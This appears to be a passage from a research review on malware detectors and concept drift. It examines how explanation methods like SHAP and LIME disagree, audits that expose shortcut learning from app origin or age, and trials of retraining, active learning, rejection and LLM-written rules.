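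The Dice coefficient measures the overlap of two lists of features as twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of both lists. Two lists of four with one feature in common score 2/8 = 0.25. By this measure, the five methods, applied to the same app and the same detector, had an average overlap below 0.3 on every collection. The methods sometimes disagreed even about the direction of a feature's effect. For one malicious app, permission to read text messages counted towards malware according to LIME and against it according to SHAP.

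Switching explanation software between one year and the next could therefore look like drift.

To test stability, the researchers trained four nearly identical forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, and explained each forest's predictions for the same apps. Across forests, the overlap between explanations was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP but averaged below 0.4 for LEMNA. Forests that differed only in their random seed gave similar results.

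This is much better than Warnecke and colleagues found for LIME and SHAP, even though their detector didn't change between runs. The number of features is one likely reason, since random sampling covers 295 features far better than Drebin's huge set of strings. But it can't be the only one, because the PDF detector had just 135 features and SHAP's overlap there was 0.411. The type of detector and the number of altered copies that the software generates could also matter. A stability score for SHAP therefore applies only to the setup it was measured on, and researchers who measure explanation drift need to repeat the test on their own setup.

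Fan, Wei and colleagues also asked how similar the explanations are for two apps from the same family. Here the detector's task was to name the family, and each explanation listed five features. Several families from the back-tests and investigations of failures appear in their results:

| Family | Overlap within the family, LIME | Overlap within the family, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GoldDream | 0.768 | 0.547 |
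| Dowgin | 0.812 | 0.504 |
| Airpush | 0.837 | 0.336 |
| Kuguo | 0.842 | 0.282 |
| Plankton | 0.874 | 0.214 |
| Average of all 36 families | 0.840 | 0.452 |

The SHAP explanations for two Airpush apps from the same collection shared fewer than two of five features on average. Finding two shared features between one early Airpush app and one later one would therefore not be unusual. To show that the family has drifted, an analyst would need to find less overlap between periods than within a period.

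LIME's feature lists were much more alike within a family than SHAP's, but they were also more alike between families (0.229, against 0.099 for SHAP), so some of LIME's consistency comes from naming the same features for many kinds of malware. The researchers note that consistency can also be worthless, because a method that always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent. They therefore also switched the named features on or off and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME did best on this test too, and SHAP came fourth of five when the task was to separate malware from goodware.

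### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how attributions move as someone alters a detector's inputs by larger and larger amounts. Their explainability stability index is

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon ,$$

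where ε is the largest change allowed to any feature, and D̄(ε) is the average change in a feature's SHAP value at that size. The index is near 0 if the smallest alteration already moves the SHAP values as far as they will go, and near 1 if they hardly move until the end. If they move in proportion to the alteration, the index is 0.5.

Dividing by D̄(ε_max) removes the size of the change from the index. If one detector's SHAP values change by at most 0.01 and another's by at most 10, the two detectors get the same index whenever their curves have the same shape. The researchers therefore caution that the index is best used to describe one model over a range of alterations, not to compare the amount of change across models.

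They do compare models, though. They tested a random forest and XGBoost, another kind of tree-based detector, on one collection of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. With one method of altering the inputs, the forest had the higher index on all four:

| Data | Random forest | XGBoost | Random seeds in which the forest scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.287 | 0.111 | 4 of 5 |
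| UNSW-NB15 traffic | 0.142 | 0.068 | 5 of 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | 0.214 | 0.159 | 3 of 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | 0.140 | 0.056 | 4 of 5 |

With a second alteration method, the order reversed on HIKARI-2021, where XGBoost scored 0.176 and the forest 0.093. XGBoost's SHAP values had moved about ten times as far as the forest's, but more gradually, and the index gives gradual movement a better score. The factor of ten is uncertain because the software reports the two models' SHAP values in different units.

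All the scores are well below 0.5, so most of the movement happened at small alterations. In the reversed case, the forest's SHAP values had already moved 86% of their maximum distance at the smallest alteration tested, about a thirtieth of a feature's standard deviation.

On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 0.980 under the first method and 0.981 on unaltered inputs, but its SHAP values drifted. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an alteration too weak to change a verdict can still mislead an analyst who reads the explanation. The drift is well supported, but they cite the low index as evidence that it was large, which can't be judged from an index without a scale.

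They didn't test malware files, and they altered each feature independently, which can produce combinations that no real network connection would have. AL-Essa and colleagues came closer to testing malware. Alharbi and Syed report that this team used features from the memory of infected and clean computers, as well as network traffic, and compared the explanations of original and altered inputs. Attributions from both SHAP and integrated gradients changed even when the neural network's classification stayed the same.

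Random sampling may explain some of the change in SHAP values, but not the change in integrated gradients, which are always the same for the same input and network. The altered input must have caused that change, so a detector can give two versions of a file the same verdict for different reasons.

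## Audits of what detectors rely on, and how long the findings hold

Researchers audit a detector to check whether its correct verdicts have anything to do with malicious behavior. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues criticize most evaluations for counting right and wrong verdicts without checking this. Audits often lead to criticisms such as "this detector recognizes where an app came from, whatever the app does". These criticisms can go out of date, just as explanations can.

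### How an audit works

An auditor starts by listing the features that contribute most to a detector's scores and picking out any that shouldn't matter. The auditor then removes a suspect feature from the test files and reruns the same detector. A large drop in accuracy means the detector relied on that feature. Finally, the auditor retrains the detector without it to see how well the detector performs on the remaining features.

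In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested two programs that identify programmers by their coding style. The data came from a contest in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Most contestants pasted a personal template into every answer, including code that the answer never used. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. After retraining on cleaned files, the programs' accuracy was only 6% and 7% below its original level. The programs had relied heavily on the templates, but they could learn something closer to style once the unused code was removed from the training files.

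Another check compares a detector with a much simpler one. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. Arp, Quiring and colleagues noticed that some buffer sizes in its data appeared almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe code. They trained a linear model that uses only short runs of neighboring symbols. At the same rate of false alarms, the linear model caught 96.3% of the flaws and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. VulDeePecker was probably relying on combinations of telltale symbols, not the logic of the code.

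Mohseni and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP can assign importance to a feature the detector never uses, so an auditor who relies only on a SHAP list may wrongly conclude that the detector uses a shortcut. Removing the feature and testing again reveals the mistake, because the detector's scores don't change.

### Malware and goodware from different stores

The coding-style audit is part of a broader study of ten pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in each. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. The reviewers found clear shortcuts in 20%. They often couldn't tell whether a paper's detector relied on shortcuts, because the paper included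 no attempt to explain the detector's decisions.

Their Android example starts with AndroZoo, a public archive that collects apps from Google Play, Chinese app markets and other sources. About 80% of the apps in the archive come from Google Play, but among apps flagged by at least ten antivirus products, about 70% come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples without checking the source will therefore get goodware mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

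To measure the effect, they built two collections, each with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps came from two Chinese markets in one collection and from Google Play in the other. They trained a linear detector with Drebin's features on each collection.

| Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
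| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because 10 of every 11 apps were harmless, but the share of malware missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app was the web address play.google.com. The researchers concluded that the detector had learned to distinguish apps by their origin.

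That conclusion is probably right, but the table doesn't isolate the shortcut's effect, because the malware changed too. Malicious apps on Google Play may simply be harder to recognize than those in Chinese markets, in which case recall would have fallen somewhat even without the shortcut. Removing play.google.com and testing again would have shown how much the detector depended on it, but the researchers didn't do this.

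### Malware and goodware from different years

Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, studied how a detector can use an app's age as a shortcut. They collected AndroZoo apps from 2010 to 2020 and trained Drebin on five balanced sets, using ten-fold cross-validation. F1 was 0.924 when malware and goodware both covered all the years, 0.926 when both came from 2018–2020, and 0.954 when both came from 2010–2012. When the two classes came from different periods, F1 rose to 0.991 for new malware with old goodware and 0.993 for old malware with new goodware.

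They then examined which features the detector used. Android gains and loses functions over time, so some features reveal an app's age. The table gives the class each feature indicated and, in brackets, the feature's average importance for apps of that class.

| Feature | Change in Android | New malware, old goodware | Old malware, new goodware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's component for showing ads | Added 2013 | Malware (0.59) | Goodware (0.92) |
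| Permission to read external storage | Added 2012 | Malware (1.13) | Goodware (0.54) |
| Function that returns the phone's ID | Deprecated 2017 | Goodware (0.05) | Malware (0.44) |
| An older function for sending web data | Removed 2015 | Goodware (0.10) | Malware (0.38) |

When the age gap between malicious and benign apps was reversed, all four features switched from indicating one class to indicating the other. The researchers then tested each detector on the collection with the opposite gap. Accuracy fell from 99% to 14% in one direction and 10% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors had learned the apps' ages so well that reversing their verdicts would have made them right 86% and 90% of the time.

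Even when the two classes came from the same years, 83% of malicious apps had a removed or deprecated feature among their ten most important, compared with 37% of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues call this difference slight, but it's large enough to suggest that such features carry some information about malware beyond an app's age. For example, spyware has an obvious use for a phone's ID.

Liu and colleagues list six published detectors whose malware samples were older than their harmless samples, all with reported F1 or accuracy above 0.96. One is from Fan, Wei and colleagues, who compared explanation methods on Android malware, using malware from 2010–2017 and harmless apps from 2019–2020. Their finding that the methods disagree on the same app still holds, since all the methods were explaining the same detector. But some of the features those methods named for malware may have reflected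 the apps' age. This problem doesn't affect their measurements of overlap within families, because the detectors in that test were given only malware.

### One web address that points both ways

For comparison, play.google.com was a sign of malware in the data that Chow and colleagues used in *Drift Forensics*, where it appeared in 10.2% of malicious apps and 0.89% of harmless ones. If a tenth of all apps are malicious, an app with the address has a 56% chance of being malware.

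The two results look contradictory, but the figures in *Drift Forensics* suggest how both could be true. Another address, market.android.com, appears in 7.37% of the malware and 51.51% of Airpush apps, and 97.37% of the malicious apps that contain it are Airpush. Airpush therefore made up about

$$\frac{0.0737\times 0.9737}{0.5151}\approx 13.9\%$$

of the malware. Since 72.74% of Airpush apps contain play.google.com, Airpush apps with that address made up 10.1% of all malware, which is almost the whole 10.2%. Among the other four families, only about 0.1% of apps contained the address, roughly a ninth of the rate in goodware.

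Without Airpush, play.google.com would have pointed to goodware in this collection too, and an app with the address would have had about a 1% chance of being malware. Airpush, an advertising family that made up about a seventh of the malware, reversed the sign of the address's weight when a new detector was trained on the changed population. The explanation method did not cause the change, since both detectors were linear.

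The mix of families may not be the whole explanation. Arp, Quiring and colleagues don't report how many of their malicious apps were Airpush. If only 0.89% of their goodware had contained the address, that would have been about 90 of 10,000 apps, very few for one of the five strongest signs of goodware. Their goodware probably contained it more often, perhaps because the apps came from other years or because the researchers extracted addresses differently.

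The address isn't clearly a shortcut in *Drift Forensics* either, since an advertising library like Airpush has a reason to link to an app store. Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn that a spurious cue in one setting may be a valid signal in another. An analyst who deleted the address from the feature list after reading their audit would have weakened the detector against Airpush.

### Audits repeated since 2025

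Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, repeated the app-store audit with newly sampled AndroZoo apps and five detectors. They trained each detector on 20,000 apps and tested it on 5,000. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, MalScan reads the graph of function calls, RAMDA uses permissions, sensitive functions and system events, and HCC also learns from family labels. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

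| Detector | Both classes from Google Play | Classes from different markets | Markets swapped for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.776 | 0.899 | 0.082 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.788 | 0.904 | 0.067 |
| MalScan | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.080 |
| RAMDA | 0.524 | 0.844 | 0.061 |
| HCC | 0.813 | 0.936 | 0.076 |

In the last column, the malware came from the kind of market that had supplied the goodware in training, and vice versa. All five detectors failed almost completely. MalScan is an exception in the middle column, where it scored slightly lower with the classes from different markets than on Google Play alone. An auditor looking only for an inflated score would have cleared it, but the swap showed that it too had learned the apps' origins.

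Some of the collapse occurred because apps from different markets differ in general. When Drebin was trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from other markets, with no link between market and class in either set, its F1 was only 0.265. The swapped scores were much lower, so the shortcut caused most of the remaining drop. The new study therefore confirms the old criticism on more detectors, though not independently, because Arp and two others from the earlier team also worked on it.

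The study also corrects an assumption behind many later audits, that any collection following *TESSERACT*'s rules gives trustworthy scores. API Graph and the *Drift Forensics* collection both follow the rules and cover 2014–2018. Trained on one year and tested on the next, Drebin had an average area under time of 0.88 on API Graph and 0.72 on the *Drift Forensics* collection. Nearly all of API Graph's goodware is from Google Play, while 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, a malware archive. Some of the apparent stability of detectors on API Graph may come from this difference in sources, which stayed the same for years. That could also help explain why Haque and colleagues found that detectors lasted longer on API Graph than on LAMDA.

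Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, audited two neural networks that detect Windows malware from a program's raw bytes. They found that the networks relied on empty space left by the compiler, which reduced the influence of the program's code. The data set was small and balanced, so it's unclear how far this applies to networks trained on millions of files. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) divides files into four groups, packed and unpacked malware and packed and unpacked goodware, and argues that even small imbalances among them can mislead a detector. This agrees with the packing experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues.

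### Criticisms that age

Criticisms that name a feature go out of date most easily, as the examples of play.google.com and the phone-ID function show. Those that name a malware family go out of date almost as easily. *Drift Forensics* attributed the detector's decline to Dnotua and Airpush, but concluded that which family caused the drift is irrelevant to the problem.

The ranking of two detectors can also change over time. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues trained MalScan and Drebin on 2014 apps and tested them on 2015 apps. MalScan's area under time was 0.45 and Drebin's was 0.71. MalScan also scored lower in the next two pairs of years, but when they trained on 2017 apps and tested on 2018 apps, it scored 0.83 and Drebin scored 0.80.

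Drebin's features seem to have stayed useful much longer than the weights learned on them. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) re-evaluated 18 earlier detectors on 124,000 recent apps and reported accuracies of up to 96.8%. Drebin's features remained competitive after retraining, although models based on function calls did better. Accuracy can understate a detector's decline, however. In the app-store audit, it fell by only 1.4 points while recall fell by 12.

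A finding about past malware can change when the data is collected again. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues rebuilt the *Drift Forensics* collection several times using its original procedure, drawing on AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in 2025. In the 2025 versions, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the 2014 training data. AndroZoo had kept receiving apps with old creation dates. New families would therefore probably look less important in the 2025 versions, though nobody has repeated the *Drift Forensics* analysis on them.

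### Criticisms that last

Criticism of how researchers tested a detector lasts longer than criticism of the detector itself. If they shuffled files from all years together before splitting them into training and test sets, their score was never good evidence about future malware, and no later data will change that. The detector may still be good, but only a proper test can show that.

The same is true of an unrealistic share of malware, although the realistic share does change. Kan and colleagues used 10%, but they warn against treating it as a universal benchmark and recommend reassessing it regularly. They report that 16.3% of AndroZoo's apps were malicious in 2023. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues found about 0.8% in a uniform sample of Google Play apps from 2021–2023. A detector that catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of goodware would have an F1 of 0.78 at 16.3% malware, 0.71 at 10% and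 0.20 at 0.8%. The criticism that a test used too much malware is therefore durable, unless it depends on 10% being the right share.

Ordering files by date has a similar complication, because researchers must choose which date to use. For about 430,000 Google Play apps, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues compared the upload date with the date of first submission to VirusTotal. They divided the misalignment between the two timelines by the misalignment that random later dates would produce, so a score of 1 means the VirusTotal dates were no better than random. For malware, the score was 0.85 in 2021, 0.98 in 2022 and 1.00 in 2023. AndroZoo's own collection dates did somewhat better, at 0.65, 0.76 and 0.90. Researchers who sort files by either date can therefore still get the order in which users encountered them wrong.

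Criticisms of explanations also differ in how long they hold. The proof that changing only the background data can flip the sign of a SHAP value will hold for as long as people use that version of SHAP. A measurement, such as two SHAP runs sharing a quarter of their top ten features, applies only to the detector, features and software settings tested.

### What an old criticism is still good for

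A dated criticism is arguably still useful as evidence of the problems a method is prone to, even if the feature it named no longer matters. The auditors seem to share this view. Arp, Quiring and colleagues chose their detectors as representative examples, and Liu and colleagues say they make no specific criticism of the three approaches they tested.

The experiments support this reply fairly well. MalScan and RAMDA don't read web addresses, so neither could have used play.google.com, yet both learned the apps' origins from other features. Liu and colleagues found that detectors can also learn the apps' age. XMal, a detector that uses only 154 function calls and permissions, reached an F1 of 0.982 with old malware and new goodware. When the researchers kept the malware from 2010 and took goodware from each later year in turn, scores tended to rise as the gap widened, whatever the ratio of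 malware to goodware. Several features that became important with the newest goodware weren't on the researchers' list of dated features, so deleting the named shortcuts would have left others to learn.

Not every detector has this fault, though. If a company trains on malware and goodware from the same sources and years, its detector is much less likely to learn to tell them apart by origin or age. Before applying an old criticism to a new detector, an auditor has to check its training data and repeat the swap.

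The research practices that lead detectors to learn shortcuts have persisted since the 2020 study. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in security research on large language models. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in security, it found at least one pitfall in each of the 72 papers it examined. Those papers discussed 15.71% of the pitfalls found in them, compared with 22% in the study by Arp, Quiring and colleagues. The two studies used different lists of pitfalls, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers have become less candid.

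Repeating an old audit also requires software that still works. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a check of nearly 750 papers on AI in security from 2013 to 2022, which took more than eight person-years. The checkers could run only 46% of the code and data supplied with the papers, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested reproduced the published results. For many older detectors, an auditor would have to rebuild the system and then couldn't be sure that a flaw in the copy was also in the original.

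## Trials of remedies

Researchers usually judge a remedy for drift by whether it restores a detector's accuracy. A remedy can restore accuracy and still leave analysts with explanations that no longer apply, but only one of the trials below evaluated explanations. The remedies differ in how many files people have to label, which often decides whether a company can afford them.

### Retraining only when the files change

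A company can retrain its detector on a schedule, but every round takes computing time and newly labelled files, and the effort is wasted if nothing has changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that needs fewer resources, retraining only when an alarm detects drift.

One trial used 23,190 Android files from five large malware families, with each family sorted by date and divided into batches of 50. The best alarm learns what a typical file in one batch looks like, then counts the outliers in that batch and the next. Suppose 5 of the first 50 files are outliers, so the ratio of outliers to other files is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 are outliers, the ratio rises to 15/35, or 0.43. That is a change of 0.32, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.2. The alarm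 works without labels, but each retraining requires them.

A neural network that was never retrained averaged 0.825 accuracy. Retraining on every batch raised this to 0.967, and retraining only after an alarm raised it to 0.949 with about 65% fewer retrainings. Because the detector would change less often, an explanation of it would stay current for about three batches instead of one.

The task was easier than malware detection, because the detectors only had to tell two malware families apart, with no goodware. Every batch also used the same 50 files from the second family, so half of each test never changed. If the network that was never retrained got all of that half right, it recognised only 65% of the files from the family that was changing.

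The gain from retraining is also somewhat inflated. For each network, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried up to 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the test files. They describe the results as an upper bound and argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned every network the same way. But a network retrained on every batch has its settings chosen to suit every test, an advantage that a network never retrained has only on the first test.

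The dates are doubtful too. The oldest Boxer file is dated January 2005, and the other four families start in late February 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale. The networks that were never retrained learned only from these oldest files.

### Choosing which files to label

Active learning reduces labelling by having analysts label only the files that are expected to improve the detector most. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a neural network on apps from 2012 and updated it every month, testing it on apps from July 2013 to December 2018.

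The network turns each app into a point in space. Training then penalises each pair of apps according to the distance d between their points:

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}d & \text{same malware family}\\ \max(0,\,d-m) & \text{both harmless, or malware from different families}\\ \max(0,\,2m-d) & \text{one malicious, one harmless,}\end{cases}$$

where m is a fixed margin. The penalties gather all malware into one loose cluster, with each family forming a tight group inside it. CADE, which pushes families apart from each other as strongly as from goodware, put about half the apps of one new family in or near the goodware.

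To choose apps for labelling, the researchers assume that the network's classification of each app is right and calculate the app's penalty against the nearest labelled apps. For example, suppose m is 1 and the network classifies two apps as malware. The first is 1.5 from both the nearest malware and the nearest goodware, so its penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The second is 0.4 from the nearest malware and 2 from the nearest goodware, so its penalty is 0. The researchers add the network's ordinary uncertainty about each classification to the penalty and send the highest-scoring apps to analysts.

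With 200 labelled apps a month, the network missed 9.4% of malware and flagged 0.48% of benign apps. The best earlier method missed 14.1% and flagged 0.86%, and a detector that was never updated missed 38%. Miss rates were higher on newer apps, from July 2020 to December 2021. With the same number of labels, the network missed 27.7% of that malware and the best earlier method missed 40.3%.

Chen, Ding and Wagner report an eightfold reduction in labels. Their network reached an average F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month, while earlier methods needed 400. The reduction is fourfold when the network is compared with several earlier methods that they improved themselves, which reached 89% with 200 labels a month.

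In June 2014, both the paper's neural network and a linear detector missed every app from the ransomware family Mecor, which made up 47% of all the malware missed. The network's selection rule picked Mecor apps for labelling that month, and the network's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear detector selected only apps near its decision boundary for labelling. It never picked a Mecor app, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. Its explanations would not have shown an analyst the problem, because it raised no alarms about Mecor to explain.

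The researchers used VirusTotal's later verdicts in place of answers from real analysts, so the experiment did not include analysts' mistakes or delays.

### Updates with few labels

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* compares eight ways of choosing which files to label, on Android apps and Windows programs. It also tests letting the detector label new files itself and train on its most confident predictions. The table gives average F1 when each detector flags 1% of goodware. BADGE selects files that would change the detector a lot and that differ from one another.

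| Labels used in each update | Android, linear detector | Android, random forest | Windows, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 80.0 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| The detector's own labels, for 10% of files | 79.1 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| Analysts' labels, 1% chosen by BADGE | 82.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Analysts' labels, 10% chosen at random | 81.6 | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| Analysts' labels, 10% chosen by BADGE | 86.3 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
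| Analysts' labels for every file | 85.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |

Labelling a tenth of the new files worked almost as well as labelling all of them, and slightly better for the linear detector. On Windows, labelling a random tenth gave four fifths of the gain from full labelling, so having some fresh labels mattered more there than which files were chosen. Detectors retrained only on their own labels did worse than detectors that were not retrained, and using more of these labels generally made the results worse. DroidEvolver failed in the same way. A detector's own labels did help when analysts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the new files.

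### A score for outdated features

The same paper turns its test for outdated associations into a score. For each feature, the researchers record a = +1 if it points significantly to malware, −1 if it points significantly to goodware and 0 if it does neither. They do this for the training data and again for the next batch, then compute

$$\beta=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Bigl(a^{\text{train}}_j\,a^{\text{new}}_j-\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{exactly one of the two is }0\bigr]\Bigr),$$

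where d is the number of features. A feature counts +1 if it still points to the same class. It counts −1 if it has switched class, or if it points to a class in only one of the two sets. So β is the share of features that kept their class minus the share that changed. Out of ten features, suppose six keep their class, one switches, one stops pointing either way and two never pointed anywhere. Then β is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

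β was positively correlated with F1, at 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers pooled results from several update policies tested on the same batches, so the points aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest. β also depends on sample size. A rare string that points to malware in 75,000 training apps may fail the significance test in a batch of 14,000, which lowers β even though the string's link to malware hasn't changed.

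For explanations, β is a useful check on one of the four kinds of change. It compares two populations without using a detector, SHAP or background files, so a low value is a warning that "flagged because of this feature" may no longer be good evidence of malware. But β doesn't identify which explanations to distrust, because it gives every feature equal weight, whether or not the detector relies on it.

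### What retraining does to earlier explanations

Every update replaces the detector, so an explanation written before the update describes a detector no longer in use. In the trial by Chen, Ding and Wagner, an explanation from the first test month would have been out of date after one month and 65 updates behind by the end.

The old explanation may still correctly describe why the old detector flagged the file, which could matter if someone later disputes that decision. But a company that overwrites its detector each month can no longer check its past explanations.

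The 2021 study of changes in SHAP values explained the same files before and after an update, but none of the three retraining studies did. Chen, Ding and Wagner found that continuing to train the old network was better than starting from scratch. Continued training probably also changes the explanations less, but that would have to be measured.

### Declining to judge unfamiliar files

Another remedy leaves the detector unchanged but withholds its verdict on files unlike those it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent to do this, as a faster and better-tested successor to Transcend.

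The first is a nonconformity score α, which measures how badly a file fits the class the detector assigned it. With a linear detector, the score is the negative of the file's distance from the decision boundary, so files close to the boundary get the highest scores.

The second step compares the new file with calibration files, which are labelled files that the detector didn't train on. The p-value is the share of calibration files in the same class that fit at least as badly:

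$$p=\frac{\text{number of calibration files with }\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\text{number of calibration files}}.$$

In the third step, the system rejects the verdict if p is below a threshold, which is different for each class.

Suppose ten malicious calibration files lie at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8 from the detector's decision boundary. The detector classifies two new files as malware. The first lies at 0.4, and one of the ten calibration files is at least as close, so p = 0.1. The second lies at 1.5, and six are at least as close, so p = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25, the system sends the first file to an analyst and accepts the verdict on the second.

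This doesn't catch every wrong verdict. The toy variant that contacts domain B scores −1, so the detector classifies it as harmless. If half of the harmless calibration files also score −1, because the detector detects only a background service in them, and the rest score −2, the variant's p-value is 0.5 and the system accepts the wrong verdict.

Transcend required training a new detector for every training file, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One version of Transcendent sets aside one group of calibration files and took 11.5 hours. Another trains ten detectors on different parts of the data, accepts a verdict if most of the detectors accept it, and took about 36 hours. The researchers chose thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted calibration files while rejecting fewer than 15%.

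Drebin was trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on the next 48 months. Without rejection, its area under time was 0.48. With rejection, the ten-detector version reached 0.95 on the files it accepted, and the single-group version reached 0.76. Thresholding the detector's probabilities instead reached about 0.53 at best. That gap is odd because, with one linear detector, probabilities and p-values should both rise with distance from the boundary and so rank files in the same order. The gap probably comes mostly from where the thresholds were set.

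In two of the three versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero every month, so the detector would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified every rejected app, but F1 ignores harmless apps correctly labelled harmless. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, or roughly 38,600 over the four years, and the whole collection contains only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps must therefore have been harmless, and since Drebin rarely raises false alarms, it had probably labelled most of those correctly.

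Barbero and colleagues' test was harder than Transcend's because the drift was smaller. Transcend's evaluation simulated drift by joining two Android collections, and by one measure its training and test malware differed more than three times as much as in their natural sequence.

Rejection leaves the detector unchanged, so its earlier explanations still describe it. An analyst also knows not to rely on the explanation for a rejected file. But the p-value isn't tied to any feature, so it doesn't show what is unfamiliar about the file. And a file can fit its assigned class well for a bad reason. A detector that had learned to treat packing as a sign of malware would give harmless packed files high p-values for the malware class.

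### Features that last longer

Google defines some Android features, such as permissions and system functions, and app developers choose others, such as the names of an app's components and the servers it contacts. Malware authors can't rename Android's own functions, so features defined by Android should last longer. Alam and colleagues measured drift under both kinds of feature, and their results support this.

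Some researchers go further and merge features, though a more general feature lasts longer only if it still separates malware from goodware. Chen, Ding and Wagner describe API Graph as combining system functions with similar meanings, so that replacing one function with a close relative leaves the merged feature unchanged. MaMaDroid groups calls similarly, and its creators argued that it would need less frequent retraining, but it did worse than Drebin in TESSERACT's back-test.

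Barbero and colleagues tried one set of merged features for PDF files. The detector stayed accurate enough that rejecting a few files raised F1 on the rest to 1.0, but the files covered only five weeks, too short a time to show that the features last.

Chen, Ding and Wagner also took account of time in training, choosing their network's settings by simulating monthly updates on the six months after the training year. Settings chosen using files from the training period weren't reliably the best for later files.

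Merging features makes explanations last longer but also makes them vaguer. The explanation "reads the phone's identity" would still hold if the malware switched to another function that does the same thing, but an analyst would have to look in the app to find out which function it used.

### Rules written by a language model

In *McNdroid*, run-time features held up worse over time than static ones, although a program's behaviour should change less than its bytes. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Trident* by having a large language model pick out the behaviours that matter.

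The researchers used the BODMAS files for which they could get sandbox reports, 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless. For each malicious file from the first month, September 2019, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the report, listed the suspicious behaviours and wrote detection rules for them. A rule might look for a program that hides a copy of itself and arranges for the copy to start with Windows. The researchers kept 8,648 of the 13,998 rules, discarding the others mainly because they matched at least one of the month's 7,006 harmless files. They then grouped near-duplicates together, leaving 2,396 groups.

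Checking explanations against harmless files is essential. When Gemini judged files directly from their reports, it caught 96.2% of malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless files. One reason it gave was that a program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on this plausible reason matched 158 of the harmless files, or 2.3%, which an analyst could not have known from the model's explanation of that one file.

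A file that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malware. Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini's direct verdict and a conventional static-feature detector. The table gives averages over the 12 months after training.

| Detector | Malware caught | Goodware flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static features, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
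| Static features, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The averages don't show that the static detector's F1 fell to 0.91 by the end, while Trident's stayed near 0.975. In the last month, the static detector missed 15.3% of malware from families it had trained on and 27.0% from new ones, while the rules missed 3.4% and 16.8%. Most of that month's malware came from known families, so they accounted for about three quarters of the static detector's misses.

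Two other kinds of detector trained on the same sandbox reports did lose accuracy, so recorded behaviour wasn't enough by itself to prevent the loss. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge keeps it from learning accidental patterns. They cite a collection of sandbox reports in which the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. An ordinary detector would treat the word as a sign of malware, but a model trained on much of the internet is unlikely to write a rule based on it.

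The model could also have seen the test files in training, since BODMAS is years older than the model. To check, the researchers collected 4,896 malicious files first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ends. Rules written from 4,307 of them caught 93.9% of the other 589, close to the 94.2% that the rules alone caught on BODMAS. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it isn't a second test of ageing, because both groups of files came from the same period. The check also included no new harmless files, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

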